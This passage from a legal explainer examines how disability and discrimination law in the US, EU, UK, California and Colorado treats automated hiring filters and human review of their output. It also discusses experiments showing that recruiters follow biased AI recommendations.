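On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin allowed this claim to proceed on the narrow ground that her March order permitted a new theory about proxies for physical disabilities, which Workday had disputed. She didn't decide whether Workday's tools use such proxies, or whether Hughes would win if they do.

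Workday told Sellers's publication that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". That would be a good answer if Hughes had to prove that the software inferred her illness, but it's weaker against the simpler claim that the software marked her down for a gap in her work history that her illness caused. Most employers would call work history a job qualification, and the ADA's ban on screening people out doesn't require the software to have identified the reason for the gap. The passages that Maatman and colleagues quote emphasise "inferred health status", which is probably harder to prove.

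In November 2026 Workday asked the judge not to let the plaintiffs sue as a class on any ground, including disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", because recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. It added that the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so this is weak evidence unless the plaintiffs failed equally often with both groups.

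If people did make the decisions, some of them may have seen Hughes's work history, which would make her case more like the recruiter's than the filter's. Judge Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. A disability class would be hard to manage either way, because illnesses affect résumés in different ways.

### When ignoring the reason is discrimination

An Italian court has held that software can discriminate by treating absences alike whatever their cause. The case concerned the food-delivery company Deliveroo, whose riders in Italy booked shifts through an app. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) explains how the booking system worked. Riders with the highest scores could book from 11 a.m., the next group from 3 p.m. and the rest from 5 p.m., when the best shifts had often gone. Scores depended on how often riders worked at peak times on weekend evenings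 and how often they missed shifts they had booked. Riders lost points for a booked shift unless they cancelled it at least 24 hours ahead or logged in within 15 minutes of its start.

Three local trade unions sued Deliveroo. They complained that the algorithm was "blind" to the reasons for an absence, so a rider who joined a strike, was ill or had to look after a child lost as many points as one who simply didn't turn up. In December 2020 the Court of Bologna held that the system discriminated indirectly and ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000. The company replied that the ruling concerned a booking model it no longer used, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*.

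Deliveroo couldn't easily argue that software has to ignore reasons, because it had already made exceptions for some reasons and not others. A witness said the company could protect a rider's score after an accident, when the rider had consecutive shifts, or after a fault in the system.

The ruling is only a modest precedent for disabled applicants. It came from a court of first instance, and the judge based it on strike participation, not illness, treating participation as an expression of "belief", which Italian and EU discrimination law protects. Deliveroo also offered no evidence of how its algorithm worked, which made the unions' case easier. But the same Italian law defines indirect discrimination the same way for belief and disability, so a rider who missed shifts because of a disability could make much the same argument, as could an applicant if a filter treated an employment gap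 caused by disability like a year of travelling.

Not every rule must allow for every reason. A delivery company needs to know who will turn up on Friday night, and a court might accept a score used for this purpose if nothing milder would work. The retailer would find it harder to explain why it needs to know about a gap that ended before the applicant applied.

### An offer that doesn't reveal who is ill

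One remedy is to offer alternatives before the software runs. The EEOC said that employers may describe the steps of an assessment to all applicants and ask whether they will need accommodations. It also recommended that vendors forward any requests they receive to the employer. D.K.'s invitation would have been better with a sentence offering an alternative and an email address for requesting it.

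A general offer of help probably wouldn't protect the applicant with the 14-month gap. She has no difficulty filling in the form, so she may not realise that she needs an accommodation. The retailer would have to tell her that its software uses employment dates, and let her exclude a period from the calculation.

It could open this option to anyone who stopped work for a good reason, such as illness, raising children or caring for a parent, without asking which. That would also help with stigma. If the option were reserved for disabled applicants, a recruiter who saw that someone had used it would know she was disabled. But if 1,000 people used it and only 100 had been ill, he could infer very little about her health.

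An offer of accommodation still works only if applicants notice and trust it. Some will assume that asking counts against them, whatever the form says. The employer also has to follow through, which did not happen with D.K.'s request.

### Dropping the criterion

Deleting the gap rule helps the applicant even if they don't disclose a disability and the retailer doesn't know about one. This is the best remedy for a rule with so little justification, and it also helps everyone else the rule excludes.

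Employment gaps are harder to exclude from a machine-learning model. The retailer could remove the field for them, but a model that has the applicant's graduation year and total years of experience could still estimate roughly how long she was out of work. The retailer would have to rerun applications with different dates to see whether it does. The EEOC's advice was to measure abilities directly where possible. If a job involves writing reports, for example, an employer should be wary of a tool that compares an applicant's personality with that of successful report writers, because a disability may make her personality unusual without making her reports worse.

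The accommodation duty doesn't normally require employers to remove a criterion in advance. British law requires shops and other service providers to anticipate what disabled customers will need, but employers only have to respond to a particular applicant. That limit made sense when a person handled each application and could respond. There's a good case for extending the anticipatory duty to automated screening, since the employer has to decide how the filter will treat employment gaps before anyone applies.

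Removing criteria can't solve every problem. D.K. needed to know what the interviewer was saying. She didn't object to the subject of the questions, which were mostly about managing people.

### Is human review an accommodation?

The EEOC's guide says that almost any change can be an accommodation, and that an employer may have to provide "a more accurate assessment" if a disability distorts a test result. The guide doesn't name human review as an accommodation, but a recruiter's assessment could qualify if it's more accurate for the applicant than the software's.

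Whether human review helps the applicant depends on what the recruiter does. If the retailer takes her out of the filter and gives her résumé to a recruiter who follows the same six-month rule, she will still be rejected, only more slowly. The recruiter needs to know that he should disregard the gap and have the authority to do so, but he doesn't need to know that she had cancer. He also has to read her application while there are still places, because the EEOC says that employers must give applicants with accommodations equal consideration.

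For some disabilities, a person may judge an applicant no better than the software does. D.K. wrote in a statement published by the ACLU of Florida that the people interpreting her HireVue results "didn't understand the realities of Deaf communication". A manager who finds a deaf accent hard to follow could misjudge her as badly as a transcription program would. A written interview, or a captioner and an interviewer who has worked with deaf colleagues, would be a better accommodation than having a person watch the same video.

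Human review is therefore a reasonable request when the software lacks a fact that a person could consider, as with the employment gap. If the test's format is the problem, the employer should change the format.

### What is undue hardship when thousands apply?

The ADA defines undue hardship as significant difficulty or expense. Courts consider the cost of the change and the employer's resources. Both factors usually favour the applicant when one change to the software serves all its users.

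HireVue's questions are recorded, so they need captioning only once. Suppose this costs $5,000, and 200 deaf people take the interview. Hiring a live captioner for each of them at $300 would cost $60,000. An employer that waits for individual requests may therefore pay more than one that captions the recordings, and it can't easily claim that captioning them would be a hardship.

Without the gap rule, the retailer's recruiters would spend more time reading applications. Suppose the rule removes 1,500 of 10,000 applications, and the retailer's other criteria would have removed 1,200 of those anyway. Recruiters would then have 300 more to read. At five minutes each, that's 25 hours of work, which is inconvenient but hardly a significant expense for a large retailer.

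An employer might argue that if it makes an exception for one applicant, thousands will want the same. Courts should ask for evidence of this, because few people request accommodations. The argument is stronger if each exception requires skilled work, such as an individual interview. A small employer may be unable to change a vendor's product, but if it receives 40 applications, it can easily read one by hand.

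### The privacy cost of protecting people

An employer that collected health data from every applicant would have a better idea of whom to accommodate and could test whether its software screens out disabled people. The EEOC notes that vendors generally can't tell which of their test subjects are disabled, which is one reason they find disability bias hard to measure.

But American law mostly forbids employers to collect this information before an offer, because many would misuse it. Some tools may collect it anyway. In October, the ACLU (2026) filed a complaint with California's Civil Rights Department about Emotify, a test made by Criteria that asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU says the test closely resembles tests clinicians use to diagnose autism, and is therefore probably an unlawful medical inquiry. If that's right, an employer using Emotify could hold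 evidence of an applicant's autism without having asked about it or offered her anything in return.

The information an applicant gives to get an accommodation also carries risks. The ADA requires employers to keep it confidential and separate from personnel files, and the GDPR has stricter rules for health data than for other personal data. This information is easy to mishandle in software. If the retailer stores "asked for an exception" with an applicant's other details and later trains a model on its past hiring decisions, the model could learn to give lower scores to people who ask.

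The retailer can avoid most of these risks by collecting less information. To accommodate the applicant, it needs to know which 14 months to disregard, not her diagnosis. It also has little reason to ask for medical evidence about an employment gap, because an applicant who lied about the reason would gain only the chance to have a recruiter read her application.

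## When does a human review step change an employer's legal position?

A human review step can take an employer outside some of the rules on automated decisions, but only if a person with real authority properly considers the application before the employer rejects it. A review after the rejection doesn't do this, and the employer usually owes the applicant that review because the rules already apply. Neither kind of review is a general defence to a discrimination claim. If the retailer's six-month rule unlawfully screens out a disabled applicant, the rejection is still unlawful even if a recruiter signed it.

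### Before or after the rejection

Suppose the retailer's software marks the applicant with the 14-month gap for rejection. If a recruiter then reads her application and is free to interview her anyway, the retailer can argue that a person made the decision. If a court agrees, the EU's ban on solely automated decisions doesn't apply. In a similar case in California, the state's ADMT rules wouldn't apply either.

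If the software rejects her and a recruiter reviews her application a week later because she complained, the retailer has already made an automated decision. The review may get her an interview, but the law still applies to the first decision. In the EU, the retailer would have needed one of Article 22's exceptions when the software rejected her.

Some employers have a recruiter check a sample of rejections before the emails go out. If the recruiter reads 5% of them, those applicants may get a human decision, but the other 95% don't. Sampling is a good way to discover that a parser misreads dates, so employers should probably do it anyway.

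### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". Under the 2018 guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

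Human review may therefore not count if a junior recruiter needs her manager's permission to overrule a score, or if a senior recruiter sees only the score. The authorities also expect an employer to record in its risk assessment what the reviewer does and at what stage.

A score can also be a decision in itself. In *SCHUFA*, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, the agency outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

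The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

A hiring vendor can be in the same position as SCHUFA. If the vendor scores applicants and the retailer's recruiter rejects nearly everyone with a low score, the score may be the decision, even though a person sent the rejection. But many vendors process data only on an employer's instructions, which makes the employer responsible for both the score and the rejection. The applicant then knows whom to ask, so the gap in legal protection that concerned the Court does not arise. Such an employer could argue that its recruiter's careful review makes the decision a human one, and the judgment does not rule that argument out.

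The Court also gave no figure for how heavily a recruiter may rely on a score. In hiring, how often she agrees with the software is poor evidence of her reliance on it. Suppose the software chooses 100 of 10,000 applicants for interview, and a recruiter who has never seen its scores chooses 100 at random. On average, they would choose one person in common and both reject 9,801, so they would agree on about 98% of the applicants although the software had no influence on her. It would be more useful to count how many of her 100 choices were also the software's. If 95 were, either she followed the scores or the software is good at finding the people she would have chosen anyway.

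### The UK test

Article 22A of the UK GDPR now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the employer relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate personal characteristics such as someone's likely performance at work. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

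In the ICO's example of the red, amber and green candidates, the employer could have made the red rejections human decisions without changing the software, by having the manager read the answers and decide for himself instead of just glancing at them.

Like *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, *SCHUFA* doesn't bind British courts, so a British employer could argue that a score is only an input to a later decision. That argument would help little if the employer's manager treated low scorers the way this manager treated the reds.

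A meaningful review also changes a British employer's legal position less than an EU employer's, because it mainly removes the duty to provide the UK's safeguards. It matters more if the software uses health data, to which the stricter rules still apply.

Oddly, these rules give an applicant the right to have a person review her application if software misjudges it, but not if a recruiter reads it with care and makes the same mistake.

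### California's three conditions

California's privacy rules apply only when automated decision-making technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that an employer can avoid the rules if its human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

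The employer has to meet all three conditions. A recruiter who reads every application thoroughly but doesn't know whether a score of 62 is good fails the first, and one who understands the scoring system but reads nothing except the score fails the second.

An employer whose human review meets the conditions in the ADMT rules owes the applicant none of the notices or rights in those rules. An employer that doesn't meet the conditions may still avoid having to offer an opt-out or an appeal, under the exception for tools that solely assess an applicant's ability to do the job. It may then not need a person to review either the initial decision or an appeal.

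A timed test of adding up prices might qualify for the exception if the job involves working a till. But the tool must also not discriminate unlawfully. If an applicant with arthritis fails because she can't move the cursor quickly enough, she could argue that the employer has lost the exception and owes her an appeal. The employer would benefit from having a person review her result before she had to make that argument.

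California's separate civil-rights regulations also cover software that only helps a person decide, as Seyfarth points out, so human involvement doesn't take a tool outside them. A recruiter in the state could therefore meet all three conditions without changing her employer's position under discrimination law.

### Influence in Colorado

Colorado's act applies to software that "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes the decision. The software's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" and affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring applicants. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained that this threshold was much lower than California's. According to Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*, the act protects only applicants who live in the state and doesn't cover independent contractors.

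The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) offered two readings of "de minimis". Under the stricter reading, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is trivial or incidental, however much other factors mattered. Under the looser one, a score may be de minimis if other information played a significantly larger role. If a recruiter interviews ten people and their scores slightly influence her choice, the stricter reading would probably cover the decision, but the looser one might not.

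Both versions contained the same presumption of material influence, which would apply if:

- the software scored, ranked or otherwise classified the applicant, or set a threshold;
- the decision-maker saw the output, or the employer used it to screen the information she saw; and
- the decision agreed with the output.

To rebut the presumption under the stricter version, the employer might show that the recruiter recorded her own judgment before seeing the score. Under the looser version, it could show that she analysed substantial other information that supported the outcome and had the knowledge and authority to decide for herself. Seyfarth warned that employers might have to keep evidence of independent judgment under either version.

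Industry groups wanted a simpler rule. The technology association CTA asked the Department to exclude any tool whose output is "independently reviewed by a human with override authority". SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked it to say that sorting cases for human review doesn't materially influence a decision. In hiring, whether that's true would depend on what happened to the applications that weren't sent for review. If software sends 100 applications to a recruiter and nobody opens the other 9,900, the sorting has decided the outcome for those 9,900.

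The August notice excluded tools used solely to summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. This makes sense for a program that puts résumés into a standard layout. But if a program shortens a cover letter and leaves out the sentence about chemotherapy, the recruiter may reject the applicant without knowing the most important fact in the letter.

### Does the presumption penalise accurate tools?

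The Department's revised draft, published on 6 October, adopted the looser standard but kept agreement between the software's output and the decision as one condition for the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected that this condition treats correlation as causation. A trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software for her own reasons, he argued, so the condition "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". He added that employers would have less reason to pay for human review if the law gave them no credit for it.

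The Chamber is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. Suppose a recruiter always decides before looking at the software's recommendation, and judges 90% of applicants correctly. If the software judges 95% correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, they will agree on 86% of applicants. If it judges only 60% correctly, they will agree on 58%. She is equally independent in both cases, but the more accurate software triggers the presumption much more often.

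Still, the presumption only decides who has to produce evidence, and usually only the employer can know what the recruiter read. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking, which is also why discrimination by managers is hard to prove. A wrongly covered employer also faces a fairly small burden. It has to tell rejected applicants about the software and consider requests for a review, but nobody has found that it discriminated, whereas an applicant whom the law wrongly leaves out may never learn that software scored her.

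Consumer groups thought the rules were too weak. In July, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking the Department to close loopholes in the act. After the public hearing in October, EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but said that deployers could use some of them to evade responsibility. EPIC was criticising the rules in general, not replying directly to the Chamber, but its criticism applies well to the looser standard, because a recruiter who skims a résumé with the score in view may sincerely believe that the résumé played the larger role.

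The Chamber also wanted the Department to exclude tools that apply fixed rules set by people, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. That would put the retailer's gap filter outside the act. The October draft already let an employer rebut the presumption by pointing to a fixed cut-off that it applied consistently. That is reasonable if a recruiter checks for a driving licence and ignores the score. But a retailer with both a scoring model and a written six-month rule might argue that the rule decided the application, and so avoid telling the applicant about either.

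### The rule Colorado adopted

The Colorado Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), who writes a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the new presumption in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. It applies when software produces a score or ranking about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. Staney doesn't list agreement between the software's output and the decision as a condition. If the Department dropped that condition, the presumption no longer depends on the tool's accuracy, but it would also cover more cases, including an applicant whom the software recommended and a recruiter then rejected. The employer could still use the disagreement as evidence that the score didn't matter.

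In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores. The presumption applies because he saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of his review. If he hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else, the employer can't rebut the presumption.

The employer's evidence can include the manager's authority and expertise, what else he analysed, and whether he had "the time reasonably necessary" to do it. Staney observes that recruiters have long tracked how fast they work but not how they decide. A company that bought software to get through applications faster may now have to show that its manager had enough time to review them.

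These rules were not yet final in early December. A court has also suspended enforcement of the act until two weeks after the judge rules on a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### A review on request

If Colorado's act applies, a rejected applicant can ask for "meaningful human review" to the extent it is "commercially reasonable". The Colorado Department of Law's August draft detailed what that would involve.

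Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did. She needs enough knowledge of the subject to judge the evidence, and training in accurate decision-making and in what information the software used. Senior managers may not steer her towards an answer, and the employer must protect her from retaliation. These conditions would be difficult to meet in a business where the owner decides everything, which may be why the draft includes "whenever feasible".

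The draft also bans ADMT from assisting in the review, and Staney reports that the adopted rules kept the ban. The ban prevents an employer from answering an appeal against a score by producing another score. It might not prevent the reviewer from using a program to summarise the file, if such programs fall outside the definition of ADMT. The ban is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, which allows a review to consist of correcting faulty software and running the decision again.

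The reviewer's task depends on what went wrong. In one of the draft's examples, a shop's software rejects a customer's application for a store credit card. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, so she can confirm the rejection without examining the evidence herself. If the retailer followed this example, its reviewer would check that 14 months is more than six and close the case.

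But the draft treats a case differently if the software lacked important information or the applicant's circumstances were atypical. The reviewer would then probably have to consider the new evidence and decide whether it changes the result. An applicant who was having cancer treatment has a good argument that her case qualifies. She should therefore explain the gap when she asks for the review, and the draft requires the employer to give her a way to do so.

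Whether a review is commercially reasonable depends on factors such as the harm to the applicant, whether the employer can reverse that harm, the cost of the review and the employer's size. The employer must prove that a review would be unreasonable. Suppose the retailer rejects 9,900 people and 2% of them ask for a review. At 20 minutes each, the 198 reviews would take 66 hours. That would be hard for a small firm, but a large retailer with 10,000 applications could probably manage it.

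The draft presumes that a review is commercially reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a "basic human need", and gives a home as an example. Losing the chance at one shop job probably doesn't qualify, even though people need work to pay for a home.

The employer must finish the review within 45 days. The draft would suspend the rejection during the review where possible, but it doesn't expressly require the employer to keep a job open. The reviewer must give reasons that relate to the applicant's evidence, and the employer must keep a record of the reviewer's identity, the date of the review and the reasons for the decision.

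Crenshaw complained that the October version still went further than the act, which in his view requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. The extra detail matters because, without it, even a trained reviewer with that authority could confirm each rejection without reading anything.

A disabled applicant also has rights under the ADA, so an employer can't refuse her an accommodation merely because human review would be commercially unreasonable under Colorado's act.

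### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of hiring tools, but oversight doesn't exempt them from the Act. Vendors must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. The employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

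The AI Act's oversight duties don't require a person to check every rejection. An employer might comply by having a trained employee monitor the tool's results, investigate odd ones and switch it off if necessary. Decisions the tool made without individual review would still be solely automated under the GDPR, so the employer would also need one of Article 22's exceptions. The AI Act still covers a scoring tool even if a recruiter reads every application. When the oversight duties start in December 2027, an employer that wants to avoid Article 22 will need human review of each decision as well as oversight of the system.

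### A fair total doesn't excuse an unfair filter

Human review changes an employer's legal position much less in discrimination law. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of the state of Connecticut were provisional supervisors who had to pass a written test to keep their posts, and all four failed. About 54% of the Black candidates passed, compared with almost 80% of the white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then chose from those who passed, promoting 11 of the original 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (14%).

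In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state argued that its promotion process as a whole had favoured Black candidates. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a fair "bottom line" is not a defence. Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and promoting other Black candidates did not restore that opportunity to those the test had excluded.

The same reasoning applies if recruiters choose among the applicants who pass a filter. Suppose the retailer's filter passes 600 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, and its recruiters then hire 30 men and 30 women. The 580 women who failed could still challenge the filter, even though the final numbers are equal.

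The result might differ if recruiters read all 2,000 applications and treated the software's output as one factor among several. In *Teal*, nobody could advance without scoring high enough on the test. Justice Lewis Powell suggested in dissent that employers might respond by making test results one factor in a single overall decision. An applicant could still challenge the software under the Civil Rights Act of 1991 if she could separate its effect from that of everything else the recruiters considered. That would be harder than pointing to a list of people the filter had rejected.

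A human review can improve the employer's position in a disparate impact case if it covers every applicant and takes place before anyone is rejected. Reviewing only the applicants who passed the automated screen is too late, because the others have already been rejected.

### A recruiter who adopts a biased recommendation

An employer might also argue that an unprejudiced recruiter breaks the link between biased advice and a rejection. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), where the advice came from people. Staub was a hospital technician and army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later told the head of human resources that he had disobeyed it. The head of human resources looked through his personnel file and dismissed him. Staub complained that the first supervisor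 had invented the charge behind the warning out of hostility to his military service, but the head of human resources didn't ask that supervisor about it.

The hospital argued that the head of human resources had no such hostility and had made up her own mind. The Court held that the hospital could still be liable. If a supervisor acts out of prejudice, intends to get someone dismissed, and is a proximate cause of the dismissal, the employer isn't automatically excused because someone else made the final decision. An investigation helps the employer if it finds reasons for the dismissal unrelated to the biased report. If the investigator relies on the report without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from it, the report may remain a cause.

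*Staub* applies to software only by analogy. It concerned a statute that protects members of the armed forces, although the Court noted that the statute is similar to Title VII. It also depended on the supervisors' motives, and a hiring model has none. The closest parallel would be a manager who sets up the six-month rule to keep out mothers and leaves an unsuspecting recruiter to approve the rejections.

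The Court's reasoning about causation is useful in other cases too, because a recruiter who relies on a biased score doesn't make an independent decision just by opening the file. But an applicant doesn't need this analogy in a disparate impact case, because she has to show the effect of the employer's practice, and motive doesn't matter.

British law is more favourable to an employer whose decision-maker didn't know about the bias. In *CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a manager doesn't discriminate directly by relying on a colleague's report that he doesn't know is biased. The claimant has to complain about the colleague's conduct instead. If a recruiter unknowingly relies on a biased score to reject a British applicant, the applicant might therefore do better to claim indirect discrimination, which doesn't depend on whether the recruiter knew about the bias.

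### What review can still do for the employer

A review can prevent discrimination by changing the result. If the recruiter sees the 14-month gap, disregards it and interviews the applicant, the filter has not excluded her. Even a review after the rejection can reduce her loss if the job is still open.

A human review doesn't help applicants who never asked for one. In its examples about housing and credit, the August draft by the Colorado Department of Law warned that a meaningful human review "does not prevent liability under any other law". The company also has to make sure its original process was legal. On that view, a retailer that reinstates one applicant with a medical gap in their work history but keeps using the filter knows about the problem and hasn't fixed it.

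A review can also add to the employer's duties. When the recruiter reads that the applicant had cancer, the employer can no longer say it didn't know about her disability. This is a poor reason to avoid reviewing applications, since the employer can be liable for screening her out even if nobody reads her application.

Human review may help the vendor more than the employer. If recruiters at Workday's customers made the decisions in *Mobley v. Workday* themselves, Workday has a better argument that it wasn't the employers' agent, but the employers remain responsible for their recruiters' decisions.

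### Two hundred rejections in an hour

Suppose a scoring tool recommends that the retailer reject 200 applicants. A recruiter sees a list of their names and scores, with a link to each application. She has the authority to interview any of the applicants. She approves all 200 rejections in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each, without opening any applications.

| Law | Does her approval help the employer? | What would help |
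|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | No, the decisions are still solely automated | Considering the relevant data herself before deciding |
| UK GDPR | Almost certainly not | Real involvement in each decision |
| California ADMT rules | No, she analysed nothing except the scores | Meeting all three conditions |
| Colorado's act | No, the employer can't rebut the presumption | Evidence that she independently reviewed substantial other information |
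| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | No, the Act covers tools that assist people | Nothing she does takes the tool outside the Act |
| Discrimination law | No | Correcting unlawful rejections before they take effect |

The reviewer's authority to interview people isn't enough under any of these laws, because she never used it to consider anyone. How long she needs for a review depends on what she has to judge. If the job is driving a van and her screen shows that an applicant has no licence, she can make a good decision in five seconds, but eighteen seconds is far too short to judge whether someone with an unusual career would be good at serving customers.

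An employer also can't rely on the reviewer's average time per application. Suppose she spends five minutes on each of ten applications and approves the other 190 rejections in the remaining ten minutes, or about three seconds each. The employer could say that a person decided the ten cases, but its argument about the other 190 would be no better than it was without the review.

If the reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 200 applications, she would need nearly 17 hours. If the retailer also kept good records, it might then be outside Article 22 and California's ADMT rules, and could probably rebut Colorado's presumption. But if she follows the six-month rule, the applicant with the 14-month gap has the same ADA claim as if nobody had opened the application.

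## Does human review make hiring decisions fairer?

Human review can make hiring fairer, but an employer can't rely on it to correct biased software. In two large experiments, people's choices moved towards whatever bias the software had. But at a Danish job portal, recruiters who worked from a recommendation tool contacted a fairer mix of men and women than the tool alone would have selected. None of this research included disabled applicants. Review on request corrects few mistakes unless many people ask for it, so an employer that knows a criterion is faulty should drop it.

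### What a reviewer can add

The recruiter who approved 200 rejections in an hour couldn't have made any of them fairer, because she didn't open the applications. She might have spotted errors if she had. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of software that scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100. Its transcripts are less accurate when the sound is poor, and even less accurate if the applicant's first language isn't English, so the software can underrate good applicants. A recruiter who plays the recording may understand an answer that the software garbled.

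A human reviewer can consider facts the software didn't have, such as the reason for a 14-month gap in an applicant's work history. If she has to defend her decisions to someone, she also has a reason to make them carefully.

A low score from the software may colour what a human reviewer hears on the recording, an effect known as automation bias. At 18 seconds per application, she has no time to listen to the recording at all. She might also follow the software's recommendation only when she agrees with it, which adds her own prejudices to the result. Having to answer for her decisions may not help either, because her employer may care more about filling the job quickly than about fairness.

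### When people follow biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people recruited online in the United States to screen résumés. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and other volunteers had rated these four candidates' work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to favour one racial group.

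The researchers simulated the AI's advice so they could set its bias. One moderate setting copied the racial bias of three real language models, and another reversed it. In the severe settings, the simulated AI recommended every qualified candidate from one group and nobody from the other. The table shows the results for the eight well-paid jobs in the experiment.

| AI's advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
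|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People copied the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only slightly when it was severe. Even among participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor, the chance of choosing mostly white candidates for a well-paid job fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

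Participants who said the recommendations weren't important to them resisted severe bias when it matched a familiar stereotype, such as white candidates in well-paid jobs. Their choices shifted by about 4 points, compared with about 49 when the bias ran against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist bias more easily when it's obvious. If so, a reviewer might not resist a low score for an employment gap, because the score looks like an ordinary judgment about someone's work history.

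Software would probably mislead experienced recruiters less easily than it misled the participants in this experiment. The qualified candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and doing so gave them an easy way to choose. They earned a flat fee, and most had little or no hiring experience. In 345 of the original 2,300 trials, they even chose the unqualified candidate, and the researchers excluded those trials. Still, an employer with 10,000 applications for 100 jobs will often have to choose between equally good candidates.

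Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link race with status. They tended to choose candidates who defied the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. This gives employers that already use such tests in training little reason to expect much from them. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that she didn't want to put all the responsibility on the people using AI, and that the scientists who build it need to reduce its biases.

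In a Brookings Institution commentary, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers argue that rules calling for a human in the loop fall short. That criticism is fair when a rule only requires a person to be present. But the experiment didn't test reviewers who judged the candidates before seeing the advice, or reviewers who heard from the applicants.

### When professionals overrule the software

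In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Other volunteers had earlier done timed sums. The human-resources staff hired one volunteer from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the person they hired had done more sums. The bankers made similar choices about loans.

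About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used one that favoured men and Germans. The last group followed their AI as readily as others followed the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. The discriminatory AI turned that into a preference for men. The fair AI removed the gender preference but not bias based on nationality.

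These professionals followed the AI much less often than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. One likely reason is that the applicants differed in age, education and income, so people could act on their own ideas about who would do well. They tended to follow the AI when its grades matched their preferences and overrule it otherwise.

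Economists have worried that a fair tool could help a biased recruiter discriminate more precisely. Suppose he hires a man unless the woman is at least five points better, and she would score 82 to the man's 80. If accurate software shows him these scores, he hires the man. If he has to guess, he may sometimes overestimate the woman and hire her. Gaudeul and colleagues looked for this effect and didn't find it. The professionals' preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI.

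Human review can still leave the disparity unchanged if recruiters override rejections more often for men than for women. The retailer's filter passes 600 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.70. If a recruiter reinstates 10% of the rejected applicants of each sex, she adds 40 men and 58 women, and the ratio rises to 0.75. If she reinstates 10% of the rejected men but only 5% of the rejected women, she adds 40 men and 29 women, and the ratio stays at 0.70.

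### When recruiters made the result fairer

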